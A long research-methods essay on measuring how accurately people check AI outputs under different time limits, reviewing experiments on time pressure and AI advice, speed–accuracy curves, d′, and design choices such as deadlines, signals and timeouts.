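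How long people choose to spend checking also depends on the experimenter's rules. The 90-second debate study paid judges in a way that could reward quick guesses, and a different payment scheme would have produced different times for the same material. Researchers also exclude answers they consider too quick. Nguyen and colleagues dropped answers given in under 5 seconds, while Zhou and colleagues dropped people who averaged less than 20 seconds. These exclusions are a sensible way to remove random clicking, but they can also remove answers from people who stopped early because the format had convinced them.

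An assigned time budget takes much of this choice between speed and care away from the reader. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, a paper on tests of attention, describes how low ability appears as low accuracy under a suitable deadline, whether a person prefers to be fast or careful. Likewise, if an experimenter gives readers of two formats the same 40 seconds, the harder format should produce more mistakes rather than an unknown mixture of mistakes and delay. Assigning several limits at random, as some experiments on AI advice have done with time pressure, also shows how much the extra seconds affect accuracy.

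A time limit has to be short enough to affect how long people check. Nguyen and colleagues set a limit of two minutes, and their finding that students caught fewer errors with highlights is valid for that limit. But the average student stopped long before two minutes, so the limit did little to equalize the two groups' checking times. A limit of 40 seconds would have been below the average time in both groups. If students with highlights still caught fewer errors under that limit, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to their stopping sooner.

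## AI advice with and without time pressure

Researchers studying AI advice have randomly assigned people to work with or without time pressure, so the effect of the pressure can be isolated. Most participants answered questions with an AI's help rather than judging an existing answer, as a checker does. The experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether the best way to present an AI's output depends on how rushed people are.

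### Prescribing for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with thirst, bloating and migraine called for tranquilizers. The screen showed everything needed to solve the puzzle, so nobody had an advantage from prior knowledge.

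The best medicine scored 1, one that worked but covered fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who always copied it would average 0.70. It also named the intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to its choice. The researchers compared four formats:

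- **No AI:** people solved the puzzles alone.
- **AI-before:** people saw the recommendation together with the puzzle.
- **AI-after:** people answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- **Mixed:** each puzzle used one of the other three formats at random.

To create time pressure, the researchers showed a countdown for the whole session and a one-minute timer for each alien. The timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. In the AI-after condition, people got another 20 seconds to reconsider. Nobody was cut off, so the timers strongly encouraged people to hurry but didn't enforce a limit.

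Swaroop and colleagues first had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared, which spoiled the comparison. Testing the same checkers at several time budgets could have the same problem. The second experiment gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none. In the table, "bad advice" means a wrong or second-best recommendation.

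| Format | Accuracy, no timers → timers | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 s → 44 s | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 s → 41 s | 41% → 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 s → 55 s | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 s → 54 s | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, the three formats that included AI didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. With timers, people using AI-before were 13 or 14 seconds faster than the others and followed bad advice significantly more often. Similarly, in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who read highlighted solutions worked faster and accepted more errors.

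Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The timers made the puzzles harder, since people without AI lost 15 points, but people with advice could rely on an adviser that scored 0.70 alone. They copied it more often, and the points they lost when it was wrong were roughly offset by the points they saved when it was right. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that time pressure hardly affected people with AI.

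Swaroop and colleagues conclude that pressure changes how the formats compare. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because finding a significant difference under pressure but not without it doesn't show that the difference changed significantly. Under pressure, the gap between AI-before and AI-after in how often people followed bad advice grew from 5 to 15 percentage points. Going by the published standard errors, that growth is about 1.2 times what chance would typically produce, and the growth in the time gap is about 1.3 times. It is much better established that pressure made people more likely to copy bad advice they saw at the start, with the rate in AI-before rising from 41% to 59%. It remains unclear whether pressure changed which format was better.

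The best format under pressure may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles in the mixed format, those who followed it more often scored 55% with AI-before and 70% with AI-after, while the others did about equally well with both and were faster with AI-before. This analysis was exploratory, but how often people followed bad advice in the first half of a session predicted how often they followed it in the second half.

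### A ranking that reversed

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found a clearer case of a comparison whose result depends on the time available. They gave 393 people a set of documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and asked them to write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. People had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

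People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they began alone, but people given 30 minutes did better if they began alone. The extra 20 minutes helped those who began alone a lot and did little for those who started with the chatbot, who also remembered less of the documents. An experimenter who tested only the 10-minute limit would have recommended early access to everyone, including people with 30 minutes, whose essays it made worse.

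Writing an essay is very different from marking a solution right or wrong, but the pattern resembles the one in the pilot by Parrish and colleagues. Extra time there helped judges most when they had only the story.

### Pathologists and hotel reviews

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Participants judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

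The researchers measured reliance by dividing the change from a person's first estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. For example, a pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 over the 280 decisions without a countdown and 0.55 over the 280 with one, a statistically significant rise. The experts' average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

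The rise is small, and part of it may come from how reliance was measured. Participants apparently had the countdown for the same images in both rounds. Hurried estimates probably vary more between rounds, and the formula counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI. Relying more on the AI also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI was highly accurate on about half of the images.

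Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make experts favor AI advice that matched their own earlier errors. Instead, the link was somewhat weaker under the countdown (a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.65 without it), though they didn't test whether the drop was more than chance. They suggest that hurried experts may follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) examined good and bad AI advice separately. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on half of the reviews. People earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer in one condition, while in another they also had to answer within 30 seconds to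 earn it.

The researchers counted how often people used good advice to correct a mistake, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was bad. Time pressure significantly lowered both when people saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Both also fell under time pressure when the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. In statistical models of all the data, time pressure was associated with weaker resistance to bad advice but had no clear effect on the use of good advice.

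Haduong and Smith attribute these losses to stressed people relying more on the AI, and one participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But heavier reliance should have raised the use of good advice. People who become worse at both using good advice and rejecting bad advice have become worse at telling the two apart.

People also had time to spare under the 30-second limit. They averaged about 20 seconds per review, so the limit was about 50% longer than the time they used. Without a limit, they averaged about 30 seconds. The reviews ran from 45 to 120 words, and an average reader reads about 119 words in 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith attribute the lost accuracy to rushing and anxiety. If they are right, the deadline shortened people's checking by more than it required.

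Other experiments have also found that time pressure makes people agree with an AI more. For a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) gave 239 people crowded picture puzzles and an AI's suggestion about whether Waldo was visible. Under a time limit, people gave fewer correct answers, followed the suggestion more often and trusted it more.

The effect isn't universal, however. In *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice from a human or an AI. She analyzed their choices with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. Advice mostly moved the starting point, so people needed less evidence to agree than to disagree, and time pressure strengthened this tendency. But when people had enough time and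 the AI's advice was only 60% accurate, they leaned towards disagreeing with it. Time pressure reduced that aversion but didn't make them rely more on the AI when its advice was 80% accurate.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision the experimenter shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Less time to study the problem didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to weigh the advice usually reduced it, presumably because people stuck with the answer they already had.

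### From taking advice to checking answers

In the alien puzzles, someone who ignored the AI could still work out the best medicine. A checker usually has no answer of her own to fall back on, and a weak judge can't reliably work one out. AI-after is therefore a poor format for weak judges, because it asks them to solve the problem first. The measure of how often people followed bad advice also includes those who arrived at the AI's second-best medicine independently, so it isn't quite a false acceptance rate. A checker may also spend most of the available time reading the solution, whereas an adviser's recommendation takes only a moment to read.

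The hotel reviews and the Waldo puzzles are closer to checking, because agreeing with a yes-or-no suggestion amounts to accepting it. Some experiments have varied the time limit for judging finished items, but the items were news stories and pictures rather than solutions or programs.

A deadline can affect such judgments in at least three ways. People read less of the evidence, they become more willing to accept what they are shown, and the countdown makes them anxious. If a checker accepts an output unless she finds a fault, these three effects should change the two acceptance rates differently.

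| Effect | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Less evidence read | about the same | more |
| Greater readiness to accept | more | more |
| Stress | fewer | more |

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, came close to isolating the first effect. For two weeks, they sent news items to the phones of 110 people. GPT-4 had inserted false information into some of the items. On a random selection of occasions, people could read the item for only seven seconds, but they could always take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy. With limited reading time, they rated false items about 0.2 points more accurate on a five-point scale, while their ratings of true items didn't change significantly. The gap between their ratings of true and false items shrank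 by about a quarter. A rush to respond can't explain this, because the rating was untimed, so people probably missed some of the false details.

A much larger experiment on pictures produced a similar result over most of its range of viewing times. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes a public website where people judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The researchers randomly limited viewing to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Accuracy on both kinds of image rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five. After that, accuracy on real photographs leveled off, but accuracy on AI images kept rising, to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. The share of AI images that people accepted as real therefore fell from 28% at one second to 18% at twenty, and nearly half of that drop came after five seconds.

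Extra viewing time helped most with functional flaws, such as a guitar with slack strings. Accuracy on images with these flaws rose by 18% when viewing time went from one second to unlimited, compared with 11% for odd anatomy or an artificial style. A short limit therefore changed which kinds of flaws people missed, as well as how many.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) put the deadline on the answer itself and found a different pattern. They showed 760 people 16 true and 16 false headlines. Half of the participants had no time limit, and the rest lost their bonus for any headline they took more than six seconds to judge. Time pressure reduced overall accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, with losses on both true and false headlines. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and time pressure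 had no clear effect on that tendency.

This is good evidence that a mild deadline doesn't always make people more willing to accept. People in a pilot took a median of 6.9 seconds with no limit, so the six-second limit wasn't much of a cut. The loss on true headlines looks like an effect of stress, but it could also have come from having less time to think. People judging a headline search their memory for facts that support or contradict it, and a deadline interrupts the search for both.

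An earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, which Sultan and colleagues describe, did find that the extra mistakes were mostly in believing false headlines. People judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a distracting task, then revised their answers with no time limit. After revising, they were less likely to believe false headlines but no more likely to believe true ones. Because the first judgments combined the deadline with a distracting task, we can't tell how much of the original error came from the deadline.

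### Which effects would an unhurried weak judge share?

An unskilled judge with plenty of time can read everything, so she won't make the mistakes that come from reading too little. But extra time won't help her recognize errors that she lacks the knowledge to spot. For example, someone who doesn't know how a guitar works won't see that slack strings are a problem, however long she looks.

Of the effects of time pressure, a weak judge is most likely to share the greater readiness to accept AI advice. If she can't assess an argument, she has reason to defer to a system that is usually right, and Swaroop and colleagues cite medical research in which less experienced clinicians trusted AI more than experienced ones did. But she would defer because she doubts her own ability, and she may not defer as much as a hurried expert. In van Rossum's experiment, people with enough time became suspicious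 of an unreliable AI, and an unhurried weak judge might do the same after noticing a few of a system's mistakes.

A weak judge may worry about being out of her depth, but she has no reason to share the stress of a countdown or to answer with a third of her time unused. Experimenters who want hurried people to stand in for her should try to keep stress low. One way is Shevchenko and colleagues' method, in which the experimenter removes the solution after a set time and then lets the checker answer without a clock. This still limits how much the checker can read, without making her rush her answer.

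Researchers have studied time pressure less in checking AI-written answers than in judging advice, headlines and pictures. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of AI answers that people had to judge correct or incorrect. Longer answers took longer to read, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time. They recommended that future experiments limit or record the time people spend.

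## Measuring accuracy at several time budgets

Cognitive psychologists have tested people under several time limits since the 1960s, usually on tasks that take about a second. They use more than one limit because an average score depends partly on how hard the task is and partly on how cautious people happened to be, as Heitz (2014) explains in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review that draws on a 1977 paper by Wickelgren. The same reason applies to slower work. Testing at several limits produces a time–accuracy curve, which plots checking accuracy against time budget for one format and one group of checkers.

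### A score that sets aside the tendency to accept

These experiments often measure accuracy with d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who accepts 84% of correct solutions and 16% of incorrect ones therefore has a d′ of about 2, while someone who accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0.

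The measure d′ assumes that each solution gives the checker some impression of how sound it is, and that the impressions of correct and incorrect solutions form two bell curves of the same width. d′ is the distance between the centers of these curves in standard deviations. The checker accepts every solution that seems sound enough to her. If a deadline only lowers this standard, she accepts a larger share of both correct and incorrect solutions, but d′ stays the same.

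Of the two imaginary checkers with 75% accuracy, Ana accepted 80% of the correct solutions and 30% of the incorrect ones, for a d′ of 1.37. Ben accepted 98% and 48%, for a d′ of 2.10. An unbiased checker's accuracy on a balanced set is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Ben would therefore score about 85% if he stopped favoring "correct", while Ana would stay at about 75%. Because d′ doesn't reflect this bias, experimenters should also report the false acceptance rate at each time limit.

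The measure is also unstable when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. If Ben had accepted 48 of the 50 correct solutions instead of 49, his d′ would have been 1.80. For Carl, who accepted everything, d′ is undefined because z(100%) is infinite. Dillon, Chow and colleagues (2014) tested 40 sentences of each kind in *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* and counted perfect scores as 98.75%.

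### Ceiling, rate and starting delay

Psychologists often summarise the growth of d′ with a curve that starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off. After t seconds,

d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t above δ, and 0 before that

Each of the three parameters has a natural meaning for someone checking an answer:

- **The ceiling λ** is the d′ that checkers approach when they have plenty of time. Errors that they lack the knowledge to recognise, or that the format hides, keep it low.
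- **The rate β** sets how quickly they approach the ceiling. Once 1/β seconds have passed after the starting delay, they have made about 63% of the gain they will ever make. Long or dense text would lower β.
- **The starting delay δ** is the time before checkers can do better than guess. Reading the question adds to it, and so does working out how a diagram is laid out.

Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015) measured all three in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, an experiment on understanding spoken sentences. Participants judged whether each sentence was acceptable English, such as "The book ripped" (acceptable) or "The book laughed" (unacceptable). In longer versions, four or eight words came between the noun and its verb, as in "The book that the editor who quit the journal admired ripped". Starting just before the last word, 15 tones sounded over about five seconds, and participants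 answered at every tone. They pressed both keys until they had an opinion, then "yes" or "no", and could change their minds. Each person heard 384 sentences and so had to answer 5,760 times.

The researchers tested five Yale students, then 22 people aged 16 to 24 from the surrounding area who were not bound for college.

| Words between noun and verb | Students: ceiling | Students: delay | Local group: ceiling | Local group: delay |
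|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 | 0.83 s | 2.69 | 1.27 s |
| Four | 2.69 | 1.22 s | 1.48 | 1.58 s |
| Eight | 1.49 | 1.22 s | 0.83 | 1.58 s |

The rate was 0.83 per second for the students and 0.78 for the local group. For someone who favours neither answer, ceilings of 2.69 and 0.83 correspond to accuracies of about 91% and 66%.

Increasing the number of intervening words from four to eight lowered the accuracy ceiling a lot, but fitting a separate delay for the sentences with eight did not improve the fit. People were less likely to connect the verb with the right noun, but they took no longer to do it when they succeeded. Johns and colleagues took this as evidence that people don't find the noun by searching back through the sentence word by word. Accuracy at one early tone could not have shown this, because slower retrieval and less reliable retrieval would both have lowered it.

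Within the local group, people with larger vocabularies had higher ceilings, but Johns and colleagues found no relation between vocabulary and rate or delay. With 22 people, they could have missed a modest one. Heitz describes an experiment with the opposite pattern, in which people with high and low memory scores did equally well at very short and very long response times, but the high scorers improved faster in between. A single medium-length deadline would have shown one group behind the other in both experiments, but not that more time would close the gap only in the experiment Heitz describes.

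Checking may not follow this curve. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found that across many tasks the logarithm of the odds of a right answer rises linearly with time, which implies that accuracy has no ceiling below 100%. Dillon and colleagues excluded two of their 20 participants, whose accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, because the formula gave very unreliable rates and delays for that shape. In the simple reading model used for the 45-second test, accuracy rises linearly until the checker reaches the end of the text, then levels off.

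Heitz writes that three deadlines are enough to describe a curve mathematically, although five to eight are common. The formula has three parameters, so with only three deadlines it will fit almost any results that rise and level off, and a good fit is not evidence that the formula is right. The experimenter can compare two formats without a formula by comparing their accuracy at each deadline, and can use the curve mainly to decide which deadlines to test.

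### Two invented formats

An invented example shows what can go wrong when accuracy is measured at only one time limit. Format A has a ceiling of 1.5, a rate of 0.05 per second and a starting delay of 5 seconds. Format B has a ceiling of 3, a rate of 0.02 per second and a starting delay of 15 seconds. A might be a short summary that is easy to understand but leaves out the steps where errors occur, and B might be a full derivation with a diagram.

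Dillon and colleagues describe a combined measure of speed, δ + 1/β, which is the time checkers take to reach 63% of a format's ceiling. It is 25 seconds for A and 65 seconds for B.

The table gives the accuracy of checkers who have no leaning towards either answer and judge a balanced set. The last column shows how many judgments each format would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, that number is about

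7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Time limit | Format A | Format B | Judgments needed per format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 62% | 50% | 280 |
| 30 s | 70% | 65% | 1,200 |
| 45 s | 74% | 75% | 36,000 |
| 60 s | 76% | 81% | 900 |
| 120 s | 77% | 91% | 120 |
| None | 77% | 93% | 70 |

A 45-second test of these formats would almost certainly end in a tie, because their accuracy curves cross at about 42.5 seconds. Detecting the difference at 45 seconds would take about 72,000 judgments, more than four times as many as Kirchner and colleagues collected in their 45-second experiment. Yet with unlimited time, checkers make more than three times as many mistakes with format A as with format B.

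The other limits would produce clear but contradictory results. With 300 judgments per format, a researcher using a 15-second limit would probably conclude that A is better, while one using a two-minute limit would almost certainly conclude that B is, and each would be right about the limit they tested.

Testing several limits can also mislead if they are all short. Suppose a third format, C, has a ceiling of 2, a rate of 0.0425 per second and a delay of 18.4 seconds. Checkers using C would score 50% at 15 seconds, 65% at 30 and 75% at 45, the same as with B. At two minutes they would score 84% with C and 91% with B. No number of judgments at the three shorter limits could reveal this difference. To measure the ceiling, an experimenter has to test a limit long enough for most checkers to finish, or include an untimed reference. Parrish and colleagues' pilot, which used three short limits,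 had this problem.

The sample sizes in the table are calculated as if every judgment were independent. If different people use the two formats, differences between the people will add noise, and the experiment will need more judgments. Having each person use both formats removes much of that noise. The experiment also needs many different solutions, because a thousand judgments of the same ten would mostly show how well the format works on those ten.

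### When one cutoff is enough

Heitz acknowledges that experiments with several limits usually need several times as many observations. With a fixed sample, the extra limits weaken each comparison. Suppose the experimenter can collect 1,200 judgments of each invented format. Collecting them all at 30 seconds gives an almost 80% chance of detecting A's lead at that limit. Dividing them equally among 30, 45 and 120 seconds leaves 400 at each limit, and the chance of detecting A's lead at 30 seconds drops to about 36%. The gap at 120 seconds is so wide that 400 judgments would almost certainly reveal it.

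A single cutoff is the better choice when the experimenter cares about only one amount of time. If a company's reviewers will have two minutes per answer, the company needs only a two-minute test, and it doesn't matter which format would work better at 20 seconds.

One cutoff is also enough to rank two formats if their curves don't cross. A format with a higher ceiling, a faster rate and a shorter delay is ahead at every time limit, so the experimenter can test the whole sample at the limit where the gap is easiest to detect. The curves may often not cross when one format is a tidier version of the other. But if the format with the higher ceiling also has the longer starting delay, the curves have to cross, because for a few seconds checkers can learn only from the other format. This could easily happen with diagrams and interactive displays, because people have to learn how to read them.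 The curves may still cross too early to make a practical difference.

When a crossing is large, a small pilot can often detect that the gap between formats changes with time. In the invented example, B goes from 5 points behind at 30 seconds to 13 points ahead at 120, a swing of almost 19 points. Detecting that change takes about 160 judgments per format at each of the two limits, or 640 in total, far fewer than the 2,400 needed to establish that A is ahead at 30 seconds. The pilot would show that the result depends on time, but it would not prove that the ranking reverses.

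Smaller changes take many more judgments to detect. If one format led by 75% to 70% at the short limit and by 90% to 80% at the long one, an experimenter would need about 2,000 judgments per format at each limit to show that the lead had grown. About 200 per format at the long limit would show which format was better there. In that case, testing at a second limit would require thousands more judgments without affecting the choice of format.

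A reasonable plan is therefore to test a very short and a very long time limit in a pilot. If the same format is clearly more accurate at both, the ranking is unlikely to reverse at limits in between, and the main experiment can use one limit. If different formats are more accurate at the two limits, or either result is close, the main experiment needs more than one limit.

### Deadlines and signals

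The simplest way to assign time is to announce a deadline and let people answer whenever they like before it. Another way is the response-signal method, in which people wait for a signal and then answer at once. Dambacher and Hübner (2013) compared the two in *Investigating the speed–accuracy trade-off*. Students judged whether a digit was odd or even while ignoring the characters on either side, which on some trials were digits that pointed to the wrong answer. The deadlines ranged from 375 to 750 milliseconds. In the response-signal version, a tone sounded 300 milliseconds before the same deadlines, and students had to answer between the tone and the deadline.

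The researchers ran three experiments with 19 to 26 students in each analysis. Students knew when the signal would come in the first experiment, but its timing varied unpredictably in the other two. The table gives the highest average response time and accuracy for each method.

| Experiment and method | Highest average time | Highest accuracy | Answers outside the permitted time |
|---|---|---|---|
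| 1, deadline | 449 ms | 94.1% | 1.4% |
| 1, signal | 600 ms | 98.6% | 4.5% |
| 2, deadline | 435 ms | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| 2, signal | 572 ms | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 3, deadline | 459 ms | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| 3, signal | 552 ms | 97.6% | 9.4% |

When given deadlines, students answered long before the longest limit and were less accurate than they could have been in the time allowed. Their scores rose in nearly a straight line and never clearly leveled off, so the usual formula fitted badly. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, people judging hotel reviews also left about a third of a 30-second limit unused. If checkers do the same, their accuracy under an announced limit will understate what they could achieve by using the full time, and the highest accuracy on the measured curve may be well below their real maximum accuracy.

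Better incentives may improve scores under deadlines. In the third experiment, students earned money for accurate answers given in time. They scored 8,425 points under deadlines, compared with the 6,969 that students in the second experiment would have earned under the same rules. With signals, the two groups' scores hardly differed (7,194 and 6,980). Dambacher and Hübner conclude that payment affects results more with deadlines than with signals. But the students in the third experiment also had more practice and shorter penalties for missing the limit, and were told to use the available time, so payment may not explain the whole difference.

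Signals control time more tightly, but students often answered too late when the signal came early and too early when it came late. Listening for the signal also slowed them slightly, so they needed more time to reach the same accuracy as with a deadline, though rarely more than 25 extra milliseconds. That delay would be negligible in a minute of checking.

A more serious drawback is that forcing people to wait can hide a difference in speed. At the longest signal, students were no longer measurably slower or less accurate on the harder digits, because they had finished both kinds by then. Similarly, if people need 40 seconds to check one format fully and 70 seconds to check another, a forced reply at 90 seconds might make the formats look equally good. To record the difference, a study could ask checkers to press a button when they have made up their minds and then keep looking until the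 signal.

### Announced and surprise limits

Experimenters also have to decide whether to tell checkers how much time they will get. A checker who knows she has 20 seconds for a long solution may skip to the last line and check the final sum. One who expects more time starts at the top and is only halfway through when he is unexpectedly cut off at 20 seconds, so the two would miss different errors in the same solution.

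Surprise limits make the points on a curve easier to compare, because people start every item the same way whether they will get 20 seconds or 120. With announced limits, people may skim at 20 seconds and read every line at 120, so the curve reflects a change of method as well as extra time. Dambacher and Hübner describe an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which students who didn't know when the signal would come were slower and more accurate than those who did, but both groups' results lay on the same curve. That is mildly reassuring, but it may not carry over to longer limits, because people can plan much more in half a minute than in half a second.

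Real reviewers usually know roughly how long they have, so announced limits are better for predicting how well they will do. Surprise limits are better for measuring how much a reader has learned from a format by a given moment.

Another method, which Heitz calls RT titration, lets people answer when they are ready unless a signal tells them to answer immediately. *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* (1988) describes a model for working out from such data how much partial information people have at each moment. RT titration keeps most trials close to normal checking, though Heitz notes that people need training to respond quickly to a signal they rarely hear.

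### Provisional answers and sorted answers

Asking for repeated answers, as Johns and colleagues did, produces a curve of accuracy over time from each item. A checker with two minutes could click "correct", "incorrect" or "don't know" every 15 seconds, which would give eight answers. If the checker changed their answer, the experimenter could also see roughly when they noticed each error.

But eight answers about one solution contain much less information than single answers about eight solutions. A checker who spots an error after 30 seconds will probably give the same answer at every later prompt. Dillon and colleagues, who collected 18 answers per sentence, warn that the number of independent data points is hard to determine. The prompts could also change how people check. Someone who has clicked "correct" three times may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or the repeated question may make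 them look again. A comparison group that answers only once, at the end, would show whether this happens.

Sorting freely timed judgments by speed is the easiest approach, but it mixes the effect of time with that of item difficulty, because people spend longer on harder solutions. Heitz used simulated data to show another way sorting can mislead. The simulation had three deadlines, with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%. When the answers within each deadline were sorted by speed, accuracy rose with time if errors were faster than correct answers, fell if they were slower, and stayed flat if they took equally long. The benefit of a longer deadline was the same in all three cases. *Fast and slow errors* describes a prominent model of decision-making that predicts the flat pattern, with no link between speed and accuracy within a condition even though people become less accurate when told to hurry.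 Sorted and assigned times sometimes give the same curve, as in two examples Heitz reproduces, but researchers could only discover this by assigning the times.

Evidence accumulation models analyze response times and answers together. Like the drift diffusion model that van Rossum used, they treat a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. Boag et al. (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, explain that these models measure mental processes that ordinary analyses of time and error rates mix up, but that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the models' assumptions. Gradual build-up reasonably describes judging which of two lines is longer, but it may describe checking a mathematics solution less well, because all the evidence of an error may be in a single step.

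### Timeouts, practice and repeated items

Checkers sometimes fail to answer in time, and how researchers score these timeouts can change the measured accuracy. Suppose checkers see 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions and run out of time on 20 of each. They accept 64 of the remaining 80 correct solutions and 24 of the remaining 80 incorrect ones.

| Treatment of timeouts | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy |
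|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Count them as "incorrect" | 64% | 24% | 70% |
| Make people guess at random | 74% | 34% | 70% |

Leaving out timeouts makes accuracy at short limits look better than it is, because most timeouts happen there, and so makes the curve too flat. Counting them as "incorrect" verdicts makes hurried checkers look more suspicious than they are. It is probably best to hide the solution when time runs out and give people a few more seconds to answer, as Pang and colleagues did with their stories. Reporting the remaining timeouts separately at each limit lets readers see how much they could affect the results.

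Practice is a problem whenever the same people work under several limits. If everyone starts with the shortest limit, they will have improved by the time they reach the longest, and the curve will be too steep. Heitz recommends randomizing the order of blocks with different deadlines, ideally repeating each deadline several times, and giving people practice trials before each block. Even then, people may carry a hurried pace into the next block, as they did when Swaroop and colleagues removed the timers from their alien puzzles. Giving each person only one limit avoids this but requires more people.

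Training reduces these problems but makes participants less typical. Johns and colleagues trained each person for an hour, and Dillon and colleagues had participants practice for an hour before six one-hour sessions. A few dozen paid readers who check solutions for one afternoon will be much less consistent, but they may be more like ordinary reviewers.

Repeated items are a bigger problem in checking than in research on sentences. Dillon and colleagues showed each person nine versions of every sentence over six days. But someone who finds the error in a mathematics solution under a 30-second limit will probably remember it when the solution returns under a 120-second limit, even in another format. Each person should therefore see each problem only once. The experimenter can rotate the problems across people so that every problem appears under every combination of format and limit. This keeps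 any one limit from getting more of the difficult problems.

With two formats, limits of 30, 45 and 120 seconds, and 120 problems, each checker would judge 20 problems under each of the six combinations. Sixty checkers would produce 1,200 judgments per combination, ten for each problem. Each person would spend at most two hours and ten minutes checking, not counting practice and breaks. If the formats were like A and B in the invented example, this many judgments would be about enough to detect the difference at 30 seconds and far more than enough at 120 seconds.

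## Hurried people compared with weaker machines

A time–accuracy curve can't show whether a weak judge would miss the same errors as hurried people, so an experimenter also has to give both the same items. Machines make convenient weak judges because they can check thousands of items without tiring or remembering earlier ones.

### A 63-millisecond glimpse

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) compared hurried people with image classifiers, using photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, usually by laying a faint pattern over a picture. People still see a cat, for example, but a classifier labels it a dog. The researchers asked whether patterns designed to mislead machines would also mislead people who saw the picture only briefly.

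They kept the glimpse short for two reasons. First, people with plenty of time classify clear photographs almost perfectly, which would create a ceiling effect. Second, a very short exposure should make human vision work more like the classifiers they used. Those classifiers pass an image through their layers once, from input to output, while the brain also sends signals backwards and revises its first impression. A short exposure leaves little time for that revision. A 45-second limit on checking a mathematics solution isn't meant to make the reader think more like a machine.

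The 38 participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Each image stayed on the screen for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast patterns then flashed up as a mask, to stop people from processing the image further. After that, people had more than two seconds to press a button, so the procedure mainly limited viewing time rather than answering time.

The researchers designed the altered images to fool ten classifiers at once, because a pattern that fools many models is more likely to fool an untested one. They also made each classifier blur the edges of the image, as the human eye does. The alterations shifted pixels by up to 32 steps on a scale of about 256, enough for people to notice. They fooled two other classifiers, not used in the design, 57% to 89% of the time.

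### Telling damage from direction

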